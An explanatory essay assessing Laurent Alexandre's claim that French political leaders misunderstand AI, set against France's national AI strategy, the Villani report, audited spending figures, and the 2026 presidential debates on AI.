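# Laurent Alexandre's critique of the French political class and national AI strategy

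## Who is Laurent Alexandre, and which French AI plans has he judged?

Laurent Alexandre is a French urological surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. Since the 2010s he has argued that France is losing the race in artificial intelligence because its politicians and senior officials do not understand technology. In 2000 he founded the health information site Doctissimo with Claude Malhuret, a doctor and politician, and the media group Lagardère bought it in 2008. He went on to write books and columns and give lectures, and an appearance before the Senate in 2017 made him far better known.

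He is also a graduate of ENA, the college that trained France's senior civil servants until the state replaced it in 2022. President Emmanuel Macron went there too. So Alexandre is attacking an elite whose training he shares. That gives him first-hand knowledge of what ENA taught, but it is awkward for any strong version of his charge, since an ENA graduate who built an internet company is himself a counterexample. (The obvious reply is that he learned his technology somewhere else.)

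His best-known book on the subject is *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), published in 2017 and again in a new version in 2023, after ChatGPT. In it, he argues that whoever produces intelligence, biological or artificial, will hold power. Schools produce biological intelligence slowly and at great expense, while technology companies produce artificial intelligence that gets better and cheaper every year. He uses two groups of companies to represent the AI industry. GAFAM is Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, and he sometimes adds IBM to make GAFAMI. BATX is the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. None of them is European, which under his thesis is a problem of power as much as of industry. Meanwhile, the French state has produced a series of AI plans, which he has judged.

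### The Villani report

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and newly elected member of parliament, six months to work out an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) delivered it in March 2018. They could build on earlier official work, including a study by OPECST, the French parliament's joint office for assessing scientific and technological choices, and a study of the ethics of algorithms by CNIL, France's data protection authority.

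The official report found that American and Chinese investment far exceeded Europe's, and that private and often foreign companies were hiring researchers out of French public laboratories every week. In many respects, it said, France and Europe could already pass for "digital colonies", an expression taken from a 2013 Senate report by Catherine Morin-Desailly. Alexandre also uses "digital colony" for a country that imports its AI and exports its best researchers, so his concern here is much the same as the official report's.

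Villani and colleagues wrote that France and Europe would not necessarily make their place in the world through a "European Google", and had to invent a model of their own. They did not rule out a European giant, but their plan did not depend on creating one. Because a handful of very large companies held most of the data, they proposed that the state help smaller firms, public bodies and researchers get access to more. It would encourage companies to pool their data and, in some cases of general interest, force them to open it.

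They wanted to concentrate this effort on four sectors: health, the environment, transport and mobility, and defence and security. They chose sectors that each served a public interest, needed a push from the state and could hold the attention of both public and private players. Each sector would get a shared platform offering data, software and computing power, plus "sandboxes" where innovators could temporarily work under lighter rules. Public purchasing, worth nearly €70 billion a year, was to favour European industry and innovative suppliers.

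They saw Europe's strict regulatory standards as a base to build on. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, was due to apply from May 2018. They hoped its right to data portability, which allows people to retrieve their data and move it to another service, would let citizens give data to public bodies for AI projects. The AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, came only in 2024.

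For research, Villani and colleagues proposed a supercomputer designed for AI and a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, the "3IA", with much less paperwork and substantial salary supplements. They thought it unrealistic to try to match GAFAM pay, but considered doubling starting salaries in public research the indispensable minimum. The other four of the report's six parts cover work and employment, ecology, ethics, and inclusion and diversity. Going by the table of contents, these four take up slightly more pages than industrial policy and research together. This reflects how Villani and colleagues understood their mandate, which was to give AI a meaning as well as a direction.

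### What the state promised and what it spent

French budget documents distinguish between money that the state has programmed (set aside in a plan), committed (bound itself to give to a recipient) and paid. Ministers announce the programmed amounts. The best source for the committed and paid amounts is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), in which France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, tried to reconstruct the accounts of the whole strategy.

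| Plan | Sum at the announcement | Who pays | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 plan (March 2018) | €1.5bn | French state, largely from existing programmes | 2018–2022 | About €1.27bn committed |
| Second phase (November 2021) | €2.1–2.2bn | About €1.5bn public, €0.5bn private, the rest mainly European | Five years | State budget cut to €1.06bn; €830m committed and €289m paid by June 2025 |
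| 2025 announcement (February 2025) | €109bn | Mostly private investors, French and foreign | "The years to come" | Pledges, some of them older than the announcement |
| Third phase, including "Osez l'IA" (February–July 2025) | €335m across the measures with a price | French state | Targets for 2030 | €210m of it already in earlier plans |
| Lecornu announcement (June 2026) | €655m | French state, through France 2030 | Not specified | Too recent for an audit |

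Macron presented the 2018 plan at the Collège de France on 29 March. The French Research Ministry's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) lists €1.5 billion of public money over the presidential term, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and disruptive innovation challenges. Little of this was new money. According to the Cour des comptes, the state mainly redeployed ministry budgets and drew on existing investment funds because this allowed quick announcements without new administrative structures.

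The state committed €1,272 million of the €1,527 million it had planned, a shortfall of about a sixth. The mix changed more than the total. Research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while support for AI in the economy fell from €390 million to €114 million, and the €128 million planned for higher education below doctoral level fell to zero. The committed total includes €366 million for defence and security, which the armed forces ministry managed on its own and never really integrated with the rest of the strategy. The civilian part comes to about €900 million over five years.

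These figures are uncertain. The Cour des comptes found that nobody had rigorously tracked the first phase, and that officials struggled greatly to produce consistent numbers when the auditors asked. The French Economy Ministry's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) had put the same phase at €1,342 million of public money and €304 million of private money. The public totals are close, but the ministry counted €290 million for the economy, two and a half times the auditors' figure. The auditors could not establish a reliable number for the private contribution.

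The 2021 document also launched the second phase, which aimed to turn research into commercial success. Its text puts the total at €2.22 billion over five years, but its own table adds up to €2.137 billion: €1,545 million public, €506 million in private co-financing and €86 million European. Of the public money, €557 million came from the fourth round of an existing state investment programme and about €700 million from the existing budget of France 2030, the €54 billion industrial investment plan that Macron had announced a month earlier.

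The government later rearranged the plan because of budget constraints and the arrival of ChatGPT, which the strategy had not anticipated. The Cour des comptes puts the final state budget for 2023–2025 at €1,055 million, a third less than announced. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed 79% of that and paid out €289 million, or 27%. (The 35% in the auditors' summary measures payments against commitments.) The flagship project, nine research and teaching centres called "IA Clusters", had a budget of €360 million, but its first commitments came at the end of 2024, three years after the announcement. The official purpose of the phase was to spread AI through the economy, yet the budget for adoption by businesses was €10 million, 1% of the total.

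The auditors' yearly averages show about €250 million committed against €310 million planned for 2018–2022, and €280 million against €520 million for 2023–2025. The second comparison is somewhat harsh because it divides the 2021 promise by three years, whereas the ministry had spread the money over five, or about €310 million a year. The payments are low by either calculation.

Larger official totals measure other things. The French government's *France 2030* (2024) puts France 2030 funding for AI at nearly €2.5 billion. That is more than twice the second phase's budget, so it presumably includes AI projects under other headings of France 2030. The Cour des comptes cites a broader estimate of €3.4 billion committed to AI across France 2030 by the end of 2024. This estimate comes from an exercise meant to link the AI strategy with the plan's other programmes, such as cloud computing and electronics.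 The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) also gives €2.5 billion, but for everything invested in research and technology since 2018. The commitments the auditors report for the two phases add up to about €2.1 billion. Anyone comparing French spending with another country's has to specify which of these totals they are using.

### The €109 billion and after

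At the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, foreign and French, "for the years to come", but gave no end date (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The money was not the state's to spend, and most of it was for data centres and computing capacity.

Stargardter, reporting for Reuters, listed some of the pledges. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned €20 billion, and financing from the United Arab Emirates "could hit" €50 billion. Together, these two made up as much as €70 billion of the total. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, had signed a memorandum of understanding for a supercomputer with a first phase of €10 billion. Amazon's pledge of more than €1.2 billion was not new. It dated from an investment summit in May 2024 and belonged to a €6 billion programme running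 to 2031. Not all the investment was strictly private, either. The Cour des comptes describes the largest planned campus, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, as a joint venture between the French public investment bank Bpifrance, an Emirati fund and two AI companies.

The public counterpart, a third phase of the national strategy, was much smaller. The measures the auditors costed total €335 million. Of this, €100 million for cloud providers and €70 million for computing were already in the state's cloud strategy, and €40 million for research chairs was carried over from the second phase. The remaining €125 million was new, including €100 million for "Pionniers de l'IA", a scheme to fund ambitious applications in strategic industries. The Cour des comptes judged the amounts announced for this phase to be far below those of the first two.

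"Pionniers de l'IA" is part of "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), the French government's July 2025 plan to get businesses to adopt AI. The government presents the plan as the latest part of the strategy Macron launched in 2018. When the plan came out, 13% of small and medium-sized French companies had adopted AI tools. The target for 2030 is 80% of them, along with all large groups and half of very small firms. The government planned a network of 300 "AI ambassadors", an online academy that should help train 15 million working people by 2030, state-guaranteed loans, and diagnostic visits for which the state pays 40% of the cost.

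Both kinds of announcement continued in 2026. Chang reported in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (2026) that that year's Choose France investment summit drew more than €110 billion in commitments, including a single pledge of €75 billion for three data centres in the north. Officials and investors immediately warned that the electricity grid and the permit process could delay the projects. On the public side, Ouazi reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had announced €655 million and a strategy for public services.

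A month later, the member of parliament Antoine Valentin asked the government in writing for the results of the first two phases, objective by objective. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he singled out the 2021 plan's target for France to hold 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. Embedded AI runs inside cars, machines and other devices.

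## Why does he say that French leaders do not understand technology?

Alexandre made this charge before France had an AI strategy. On 9 November 2016 he gave private evidence to two members of OPECST, the member of parliament Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, who were preparing a report on AI. According to their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), he argued that the market was heading for a duopoly of American and Chinese giants. He said France had strong researchers, promising start-ups and people who could write code, but lacked the data that AI systems learn from. He added that the political world was immature on these questions, running late, and in "technological denial" even though it depended on digital technology itself.

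Being immature and being in denial are different faults, and he has been mixing them ever since.

### The Senate hearing of January 2017

On 19 January 2017 OPECST held a day of public hearings at the Senate, and Alexandre spoke in the round table on politics, society and the economy. He said France was a third-world country in AI. It exported its specialists and imported AI, which 65 million French people used on their phones 180 times a day. Unless it had platforms on the American or Chinese scale, it would be "the Zimbabwe of 2080". He said the 55 people at WhatsApp had created $23 billion of value in four years, twice as much as the 130,000 workers of the carmaker PSA had in a century. He predicted that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030, and that by 2050 everyone whose skills did not complement AI would be unemployed or in a subsidised job. He therefore wanted France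 to reform its schools and vocational training. He called a universal basic income suicidal.

Alexandre said little about politicians' understanding of technology in the speech that made him famous. He regretted that more members of parliament had not come that afternoon. Near the end, he said it was a pity that politicians did not grasp the scale of a task that would last decades, and he called them "handicapés du mulot", a joke about people who cannot work a computer mouse. The rest of the speech is an argument about industry, jobs and schools that does not depend on whether politicians understand AI.

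"We are speechless," said Gillot, who was chairing. Alexandre replied that he had been holding back.

The other speakers had plenty to say. Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée chaired the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an independent advisory council on employment. She had just presented its study, which found that automation threatened fewer than 10% of French jobs but would change the content of about half. Alexandre said the council underestimated AI. She answered that so much certainty surprised her. Shops had known for years how to automate their checkouts and still had not finished doing it, and some people had an interest in exaggerating the speed of change because it helped them raise money. Alexandre protested that he had no certainties and had called the future unpredictable. (He had indeed called these technologies very unpredictable, but he had also given the figure of 100% for 2050.)

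Jean Ponce, who ran the computer science department at the École normale supérieure, disputed Alexandre's technical claims. Alexandre had cited a study as showing that a bad algorithm with a lot of data beats a good one with little. Ponce said this was untrue, and so was the idea that France was a third-world country in AI. Alexandre then made the narrower claim that France was a massive net importer of AI. When he said that 99% of the AI the French consumed reached them through Google's Android and Apple's iOS, Ponce pointed out that Android is an operating system.

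Jean-Claude Heudin, an AI practitioner who directed the Institut de l'Internet et du multimédia, had said much the same thing as Alexandre about algorithms and data a few minutes earlier, although he considered AI a French strength. Alexandre's narrower claim about imports also seems reasonable if it means that most French people got their AI through American products. The 99% looks like a figure of speech.

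None of these exchanges was about whether politicians understood AI. The best evidence against that part of the charge came from Henri Verdier, then the French state's digital director, who was on the same panel. Verdier also worried about France becoming a digital colony, but he thought the country was only two or three years behind in big data and could still catch up. He made good, specific points about how machine learning fails. He explained that publishing a learning system's source code does not make its decisions understandable, and described American parole algorithms that had absorbed ethnic prejudice from their statistics. He also warned that an algorithm could select tax audits with 90% effectiveness and still miss an entire category of fraud. Alexandre, whose charge became famous that day, said that he largely shared Verdier's view.

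L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) reports that the twenty-minute, fixed-shot video of the speech drew a million views on Facebook in a week and 1.25 million by February. Most of those viewers presumably never heard Ponce or Carrère-Gée, who raised their objections after the speech. L'Obs also placed Alexandre among the French speakers who could charge €5,000 to €12,000 a talk. Carrère-Gée's remark about interests therefore applies to him too, but it doesn't establish whether he is right.

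### Twenty years of leaders who missed it

Soon after publishing *La Guerre des intelligences* in 2017, Alexandre made the charge much more directly in an interview with Miailhe, in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*. He said Europeans had failed for thirty years to see the internet and AI coming. For twenty years, their leaders and regulators such as the CNIL had not understood the revolution under way. He blamed Europeans for the result, saying that the American companies were excellent "and we are useless". He added that there was no world conspiracy and that the American companies had not cheated.

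Alexandre argued that AI came from large consumer platforms that collected huge amounts of data, while the French and other Europeans had assumed it would come from IT services companies such as Atos and had treated it as a matter of writing code. Because of this misunderstanding, European leaders concentrated on consumer protection and competition law and never really tried to create a single market for data. When the French argued about Google, they mostly asked where it paid its taxes, but Alexandre thought they should have asked how to get European companies of the same kind.

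This argument is much better than the joke about the mouse because Alexandre identifies a particular mistake and explains how it did damage. Part of it can also be checked against the Villani report, whose proposals on data show that by March 2018 the official strategy no longer treated AI as a matter of code alone, whatever French officials had believed earlier. The remaining disagreement was about whether Europe needed tech giants of its own.

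His argument about regulators is weaker. Alexandre complained that Europe had 28 different laws and 28 versions of the CNIL, and that it put the consumer ahead of an industrial base. But a regulator might restrict the use of data because it does not understand what the data are for, or because it does understand and cares more about privacy. Alexandre was more careful in his private evidence of 2016, where he said that Europe had to choose, since insisting on traceable algorithms would always hold back a European AI industry. The CNIL could understand that choice and still disagree with him, so its disagreement is not evidence that it has failed to understand.

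Alexandre's example of an ignorant leader was Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, who had boasted of not owning a smartphone. Alexandre asked how Europe could get anywhere like that, and said it needed a geek in charge. Juncker is from Luxembourg, so he is an odd example to use against the French political class. His boast does show that he did not expect avoiding the most important consumer technology of his time to hurt him politically. But it is weak evidence of what he knew about the data economy, and no evidence about the hundreds of other people Alexandre was accusing.

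A bigger problem is that, in the same interview, Alexandre said the speed of AI's progress had surprised even its promoters, and that the heads of the American giants, notably Google and Facebook, had not seen it coming. Failing to foresee it is therefore poor evidence that someone does not understand technology.

Alexandre's own forecasts support the same point. At the Senate he said he did not believe in "strong" AI for several centuries, and that sovereignty and schools were more urgent than fantasies about it. In November 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because by strong AI he had meant self-aware AI. Still, a member of parliament who took his advice in 2017 would have concluded that they did not need to worry about machines of generally superhuman ability. He was early on other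 matters, telling de Ganay and Gillot that mediocre human coding would not hold out against AI beyond 2025.

### The 2026 version

By the summer of 2026, with a presidential election due the following April, others were also asking whether French politicians understood technology. Atlantico (2026) published a report card on the politicians at the VivaTech trade fair, with Alexandre among the contributors, and asked who had really grasped the scale of the challenge. In August, after the annual gathering of the employers' federation MEDEF, FW.MEDIA's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) discussed what the candidates had "really understood" about technological power.

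Alexandre co-wrote a book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"). He discussed it with the technology journalist Colombain (2026) in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, an interview titled after his call to dismiss every senior official who does not understand AI. He called the 2027 election the last chance because he expects superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term and believes society is doing nothing to prepare. The universities appal him most. He said their leaders plan the future of French higher education without even mentioning AI.

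But in this interview he conceded, as he had not to Miailhe, that politicians are not all in the same position. He said that some know AI very well, while others understand what is at stake but do not know how to talk about it, because the subject frightens people and there is no simple answer. Many, he said, do not even use AI and just repeat their advisers' notes.

This claim is much more modest than the one in the headlines, and more believable. It also makes it easier to see that Alexandre is combining several complaints. Politicians may not know what AI can do, may never use it, or may know only what an adviser has written for them. They may understand it well but keep quiet because the subject loses votes. Or they may have the facts and refuse to believe them, which is roughly what he means by denial. These complaints partly conflict, because a minister who avoids talking about job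 losses for electoral reasons has to understand that there might be some.

The complaint that leaders do not use the tools is the easiest to check, at least in principle, and it is more serious now than when Juncker was boasting about his phone. AI systems change so quickly that someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will badly underestimate them, however many briefings they have read. The French state has started to address this for its staff. Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, mentions the deployment of an AI assistant in the civil service in June 2026. However, the deployment does not show who uses the assistant, or whether ministers use such tools.

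Axelle Lemaire, the minister for digital affairs, defended the use of advisers' notes at the 2017 hearing, where she arrived after Alexandre's round table. She said politicians had to trust experts on such a complex subject. Alexandre, a surgeon, does this too. In his Senate speech he twice relied on forecasts by Yann LeCun, the French researcher who led AI research at Facebook, once about radiologists and once about the distant danger of hostile machines. (Ponce, who knew LeCun well, said LeCun would shudder at the claim about bad algorithms.) Since everyone needs second-hand knowledge on this subject, it matters more whether a minister can tell a good note from a bad one, and a minister who has never used AI probably can't.

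Electoral incentives explain much of French leaders' behaviour, even if they understand technology. When Alexandre told Colombain that "our cowardice" towards school pupils and students was catastrophic, he was describing people who know something unpleasant and won't say it. Atlantico's *Présidentielle 2027, la réalité accélère, pas les candidats* (2026) adds difficulty in thinking about the long term, the weight of institutions and a culture of precaution, all of which would also affect an elected technology expert.

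Alexandre's charge of denial is the hardest of his complaints to test, because he can count any disagreement with his forecasts as denial. A fair test would need a politician who accepts a fact and then acts as if it were false.

### What would show that a politician understands AI?

A politician could show that they understand technology by explaining a specific way in which AI succeeds or fails, saying what a policy gives up as well as what it gains, answering a follow-up question without notes, and changing a plan when the technology changes. These are better evidence than owning the right device or using the right words, which an adviser can supply. Verdier easily passes the first test, but he was an official and former entrepreneur rather than a politician.

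Villani, who has a Fields Medal, is the obvious counterexample among elected politicians. But his medal was not for work on AI, and one mathematician does not show that parliament as a whole understands technology. Philippe, when he was prime minister, chose Villani to report on AI strategy. Asking a mathematician for advice is a reasonable choice for a leader who knows he does not understand the subject. Alexandre's charge therefore has to be that leaders like Philippe did not understand what such advisers told them, or would not act on it.

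OPECST's work is better evidence about parliament because it shows how members learned about AI. De Ganay and Gillot visited Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, and met people from Google, Facebook and Apple. In Britain they went to the Alan Turing Institute and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the long-term risks of AI. The evidence they collected in France was often technical. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher at the national computer science institute Inria, told them that changing a few pixels in a picture of a truck could make a recognition system classify it as something else with 99% confidence. He also explained that the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol could not play draughts against a child without being completely reprogrammed.

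By early 2017, at least two of the French parliament's more than 900 members had done serious work on AI, and parliament had an office whose job was to inform the others. Alexandre's complaint about the attendance that afternoon probably comes closer to the real weakness than anything he said about mice, because it is much less clear how far this knowledge had spread among the members.

The candidates' debates of 2026 are a test of the people who might govern. NewsTele's *BFMTV diffusera « Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle » vendredi* (2026) announced that eight politicians would debate AI at the Vélodrome in Marseille on 25 September. Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer* reports what they said. The Socialist Olivier Faure wanted a scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, regular international conferences to set common rules, and an authority to assess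 the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, complained that France was missing from a UN working group that already had about twenty countries. Alexandre Loubet, of the far-right Rassemblement National (RN), wanted France to specialise in fields where it has advantages, such as robotics. Sarah Knafo, of the far-right party Reconquête, saw a chance to cut 800,000 civil service posts.

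These are recognisable policies, and some are quite specific. Regards was less impressed with the talk of sovereignty. It observed that everyone used the word, but for opposite choices, such as welcoming the American giants or trying to get free of them, and that hosting other people's AI does not give a country control of its own. The article also doesn't mention AI that outperforms humans in general, which Alexandre thinks the next president will have to deal with. The article is short and the debate lasted two hours, so the magazine may have left this out. If the subject never came up, its absence is the best evidence in either debate for his charge of denial.

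Five candidates met again on 4 December at the Adopt AI summit in Paris, 134 days before the first round, according to RTL's *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* that all five wanted "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing AI and about European digital rules. Kagni (2026), writing for the parliamentary channel LCP, describes a long argument about the civil service. Bruno Retailleau, of the conservative party Les Républicains, said AI could free up nearly 300,000 posts. He would move half of them to front-line work and leave the other half unfilled as people retired. Philippe, now a candidate himself, wanted to reduce numbers "a bit". Marine Le Pen, for the RN, thought the ministries had too little AI and wanted it to make civil servants more productive without requiring dismissals. Raphaël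 Glucksmann, for the Socialists and his own party Place publique, opposed using AI to cut posts and said the others were repeating obsessions that predated AI.

Glucksmann had a point. Across the two debates, candidates discussing the same technology and the same civil service proposed cutting anywhere from zero to 800,000 posts. L'Internaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie… Les programmes des candidats* (2026) found the same split in their programmes. The right and centre favoured investment and replacing civil servants, while the left and the RN favoured sovereignty, regulation and protecting jobs. One would expect roughly this pattern if the candidates had started from their existing views on the size of the state and added AI afterwards. Carrère-Gée's council had used a better method nine years earlier. It examined the working conditions and tasks of each occupation,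 assessed which tasks machines could take over, and refused to give a precise total because no clear threshold existed. A candidate who could defend a number of posts in that way would have shown some understanding of AI.

Even so, the debates are weak evidence of what candidates know, because they had time to prepare and a well-briefed candidate can sound just like a well-informed one. The debates do show that French politicians aren't ignoring AI, a complaint that was fairer in 2017.

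Bad policy also doesn't prove that politicians are ignorant, though Alexandre often argues as if it does. The second phase of the national strategy, for example, set aside 1% for adoption by businesses. Ministers may not have understood what adoption would take, or they may have understood but lost an argument with the budget ministry, or preferred research centres because a minister can publicly open one. The accounts would look the same in each case. Good policy doesn't prove understanding either, since a minister can sign an excellent plan without understanding it. The government's change of plan after ChatGPT is a slightly better test. It suggests that somebody was paying attention, though budget cuts also contributed to the change.

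People can agree with Alexandre's diagnosis without sharing his politics. On the day of the December debate, a collective called IA Réveillons-nous ("AI, let's wake up") held a press conference in a Paris theatre. La Brèche (2026) covered it under a headline describing the subject as too big for the political class. The collective's founder, Laura Operti, is a musician who refused to play AI-generated pieces after discovering that she had been hired to perform them. The collective is petitioning for a citizens' convention on AI.

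## What did he say of the Villani report and Macron's plans, and do his spending comparisons hold?

Just after the Villani report came out, Alexandre was kinder to France than his other statements would suggest. In April 2018 the online magazine European Scientist quoted him as saying that France was "seeing real progress" in both artificial and biological intelligence. He reserved his scorn for the European Union, saying the level of thinking there was "rock bottom". In a report from its 2018–2019 session, the French Senate likewise credited the Villani report and the 2018 plan with putting France at the forefront of European action.

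The magazine's article was about the Villani report, but in the quoted remarks Alexandre judged neither the report nor the €1.5 billion. The magazine, not Alexandre, compared that sum with €13 billion of Chinese investment. A direct verdict from him on the report that spring is hard to find. He may have given one in his columns for L'Express or in his 2019 book on AI and democracy, but it can't be inferred from the April remark.

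### The Paris region's €20 million and his €100 billion

His reaction to a smaller plan that autumn is clearer. On 15 October 2018 Valérie Pécresse, the president of the Île-de-France region around Paris, announced 15 measures to make the region the world capital of AI. They had a budget of €20 million over several years and included pilot projects for about a hundred small and medium-sized firms, investments in start-ups and a secondary school specialising in AI. The technology writer Olivier Ezratty discussed Alexandre's tweet about the plan in Opinions Libres' *Le plan IA de la Région Ile de France* (2018), and wrote that Alexandre thought France needed €100 billion to make up its deficit in AI.

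€100 billion is 5,000 times the region's budget of €20 million. Ezratty, whom the region had consulted, agreed that its budget was not much but called €100 billion delusions of grandeur. It was twice the national education budget, he wrote, and French companies could not supply it either, because France had so few large technology firms that made products. The biggest, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, had total sales of about $10 billion.

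How mad the figure was depends on details missing from Ezratty's summary, which gives no period and does not make clear whether France or Europe was to pay. €100 billion was about 4% of French GDP in 2018 but only about 0.6% of the EU's. OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018) records that Villani had told parliament in April that American investment in computing hardware exceeded all of Europe's by several tens of billions of dollars, and that Europe would one day have to close at least part of this gap to stay competitive. Alexandre's figure was useless as a reply to a regional council, but as a sum for the whole of Europe, public and private, it was not far from the scale of the problem as Villani described it.

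### Amazon, the CNRS and researchers' pay

Alexandre set out his spending argument more fully in an interview with the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, apparently in early 2024. He said Amazon's research and development budget exceeded $70 billion a year, twenty times that of the CNRS, France's national research centre. He put French research and development spending at 2.2% of GDP, against 5% in South Korea and Israel. He also said a young AI specialist at the CNRS or Inria earned €3,500 net (he presumably meant per month), and that Google paid at least ten times more.

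The Amazon number is right, but it covers more than research. Amazon's annual report for 2022 shows about $73 billion for "technology and content", which includes the cost of running servers and data centres and the pay of people who maintain the online shops. Amazon doesn't give a separate figure for research. A year later it gave the line a more accurate name, "technology and infrastructure", and the total had risen to about $86 billion.

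The CNRS had a budget of about €4 billion, so "twenty times" is roughly right as well. But the CNRS is a public body that covers fields from archaeology to particle physics, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI. The US National Science Foundation had less than $10 billion a year at the time, so one could use Alexandre's method to conclude that the American state was hopelessly behind too.

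His 2.2% figure for France is correct for the early 2020s. According to OECD figures, South Korea spent about 5% and Israel about 6%, so he understated Israel's lead. But the two countries he expects to dominate AI, the United States and China, spent about 3.5% and 2.6%, which is not very far above France. These percentages cover all research and development, most of it by companies. France trails the United States mainly in company spending, so a bigger CNRS would not close the gap.

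Alexandre's salary comparison holds up best, although it is also vague. Ten times €3,500 a month is €420,000 a year, which is believable for an established researcher at a leading American laboratory but much less so for a beginner in Paris. The comparison is still more meaningful than the one between Amazon's budget and that of the CNRS, because Google and the CNRS compete for the same people.

Bertrand Pailhès, the government's coordinator for AI strategy, gave parliament similar evidence in September 2019, recorded in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019). Research chairs at France's new AI institutes were worth between €250,000 and €1 million per researcher, while chairs in the United States or Canada were worth €5 million to €20 million for the biggest names. Pailhès also cited an estimate that only 22,000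 people with doctorates worldwide could work on AI in 2017, and described them as extremely mobile. With so few people to hire, a few rich employers could seriously weaken a public laboratory by recruiting its researchers.

### €1.5 billion against €13 billion

Whether the comparison with China in European Scientist holds depends heavily on the choice of measure. The Chinese figure is also uncertain. The magazine gave no source for its €13 billion between 2016 and 2019. Pailhès credited the newspaper La Tribune with a figure of $13.5 billion over three years, and a member of the public who put a question to Villani said China planned to spend €19 billion. The table uses the €13 billion figure, spread over three years, and spreads the French money over five. It uses 2018 populations (67 million and 1.4 billion) and GDP (about €2.4 trillion and €11.8 trillion).

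| Measure | France (2018 plan) | China | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | €1.5bn | €13bn | China, about 9 times |
| Per year | €300m | €4.3bn | China, about 14 times |
| Per inhabitant per year | €4.50 | €3.10 | France, about 1.4 times |
| Per year as a share of GDP | 0.013% | 0.037% | China, about 3 times |

China's lead is biggest in money per year, because the French promise covered a longer period. France leads per inhabitant, but China leads as a share of GDP, since its average income was only about a quarter of France's. If "2016 to 2019" means four calendar years, the gaps change but the same country still leads on each measure.

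France's lead per inhabitant is fragile, though. The roughly €900 million that the state actually committed to the civilian part of the plan comes to €2.70 per inhabitant per year, less than the Chinese figure, which may or may not include military spending. Researchers and buildings were also cheaper in China, so each euro bought more there.

Which of these measures is best depends on the purpose. The share of GDP is a reasonable guide to how hard a country is trying, and spending per inhabitant makes sense for schools or training. Neither helps much in judging whether a country can train a leading AI model. Small countries get no discount on Nvidia chips, and a training run costs the same in Luxembourg as in California, so Luxembourg could lead the world in AI spending per inhabitant and still be unable to afford one. Star researchers also compare the absolute salaries on offer. So Alexandre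 is right to care about absolute amounts when he is talking about computing power and pay.

### What a company's total leaves out

Ezratty thought that Alexandre's taste for huge sums came from company announcements, such as the $15 billion promised by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Ezratty had already criticized that figure in the spring, in Opinions Libres' *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*. He wrote that most of it was a reserve for buying other companies, and that Alibaba planned to recruit only about 100 AI researchers, few compared with the number in any Western country's public sector. He also warned against mixing research with development, estimating that the largest technology companies had at least 25 developers for every researcher.

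Ezratty's best example was the comparison critics had made between the Île-de-France plan and a new $1 billion AI college at MIT. He pointed out that the money came from private donors and that MIT had so far raised about two thirds of it. The college would probably be funded from the interest, a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Adjusting for the size of the two economies, he put the French equivalent of the full $1 billion at about €120 million, half of what the entrepreneur Xavier Niel had spent on the Paris start-up campus Station F.

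The French total leaves things out as well. Pailhès told parliament that the €1.5 billion came on top of the existing research system, such as the laboratories at Inria and the CNRS, and that a fair comparison would include that system. In 2021 the French Economy Ministry reported that national and regional aid for AI innovation projects had risen from €170 million in 2018 to more than €1 billion in 2021. If that is right, aid in 2021 alone equalled about two thirds of the five-year plan, although the figure depends heavily on what officials counted as an AI project.

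Pailhès used the word "additional", but the Cour des comptes later found that the state had mainly redeployed existing budgets. Both can be true if ministries moved money into AI from other subjects. That would increase spending on AI but not France's total spending on technology, and Alexandre was complaining about both.

### What Villani answered

Villani had to answer the charge of stinginess almost at once. On 5 April 2018 the member of parliament Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked him what his proposals would cost. He said his team had done many calculations but had deliberately left the figures out of the report. The amounts for research, defence, training and transport differ greatly, and he thought a single total would hide this by adding "cabbages to carrots". Ezratty used the same expression about Alibaba. Villani noted that an earlier government report had envisaged €1.5 billion over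 about ten years, while Macron was promising the same sum over five.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thought Macron was cutting back, but it doesn't address whether the original sum was enough. The member of the public who cited the €19 billion asked that directly. Villani (2018) replied in writing, in *Réponse de Cédric Villani, premier vice-président de l'OPECST, à 26 questions d'internautes*, that the Chinese and French economies had different structures, that France expected a lot of private investment, and that China's proper rival was Europe as a whole. He said the money announced covered only the activities most exposed to international competition, mainly research, early industrial development and defence. He called it "a very good start" for those activities and said the next steps were what mattered now.

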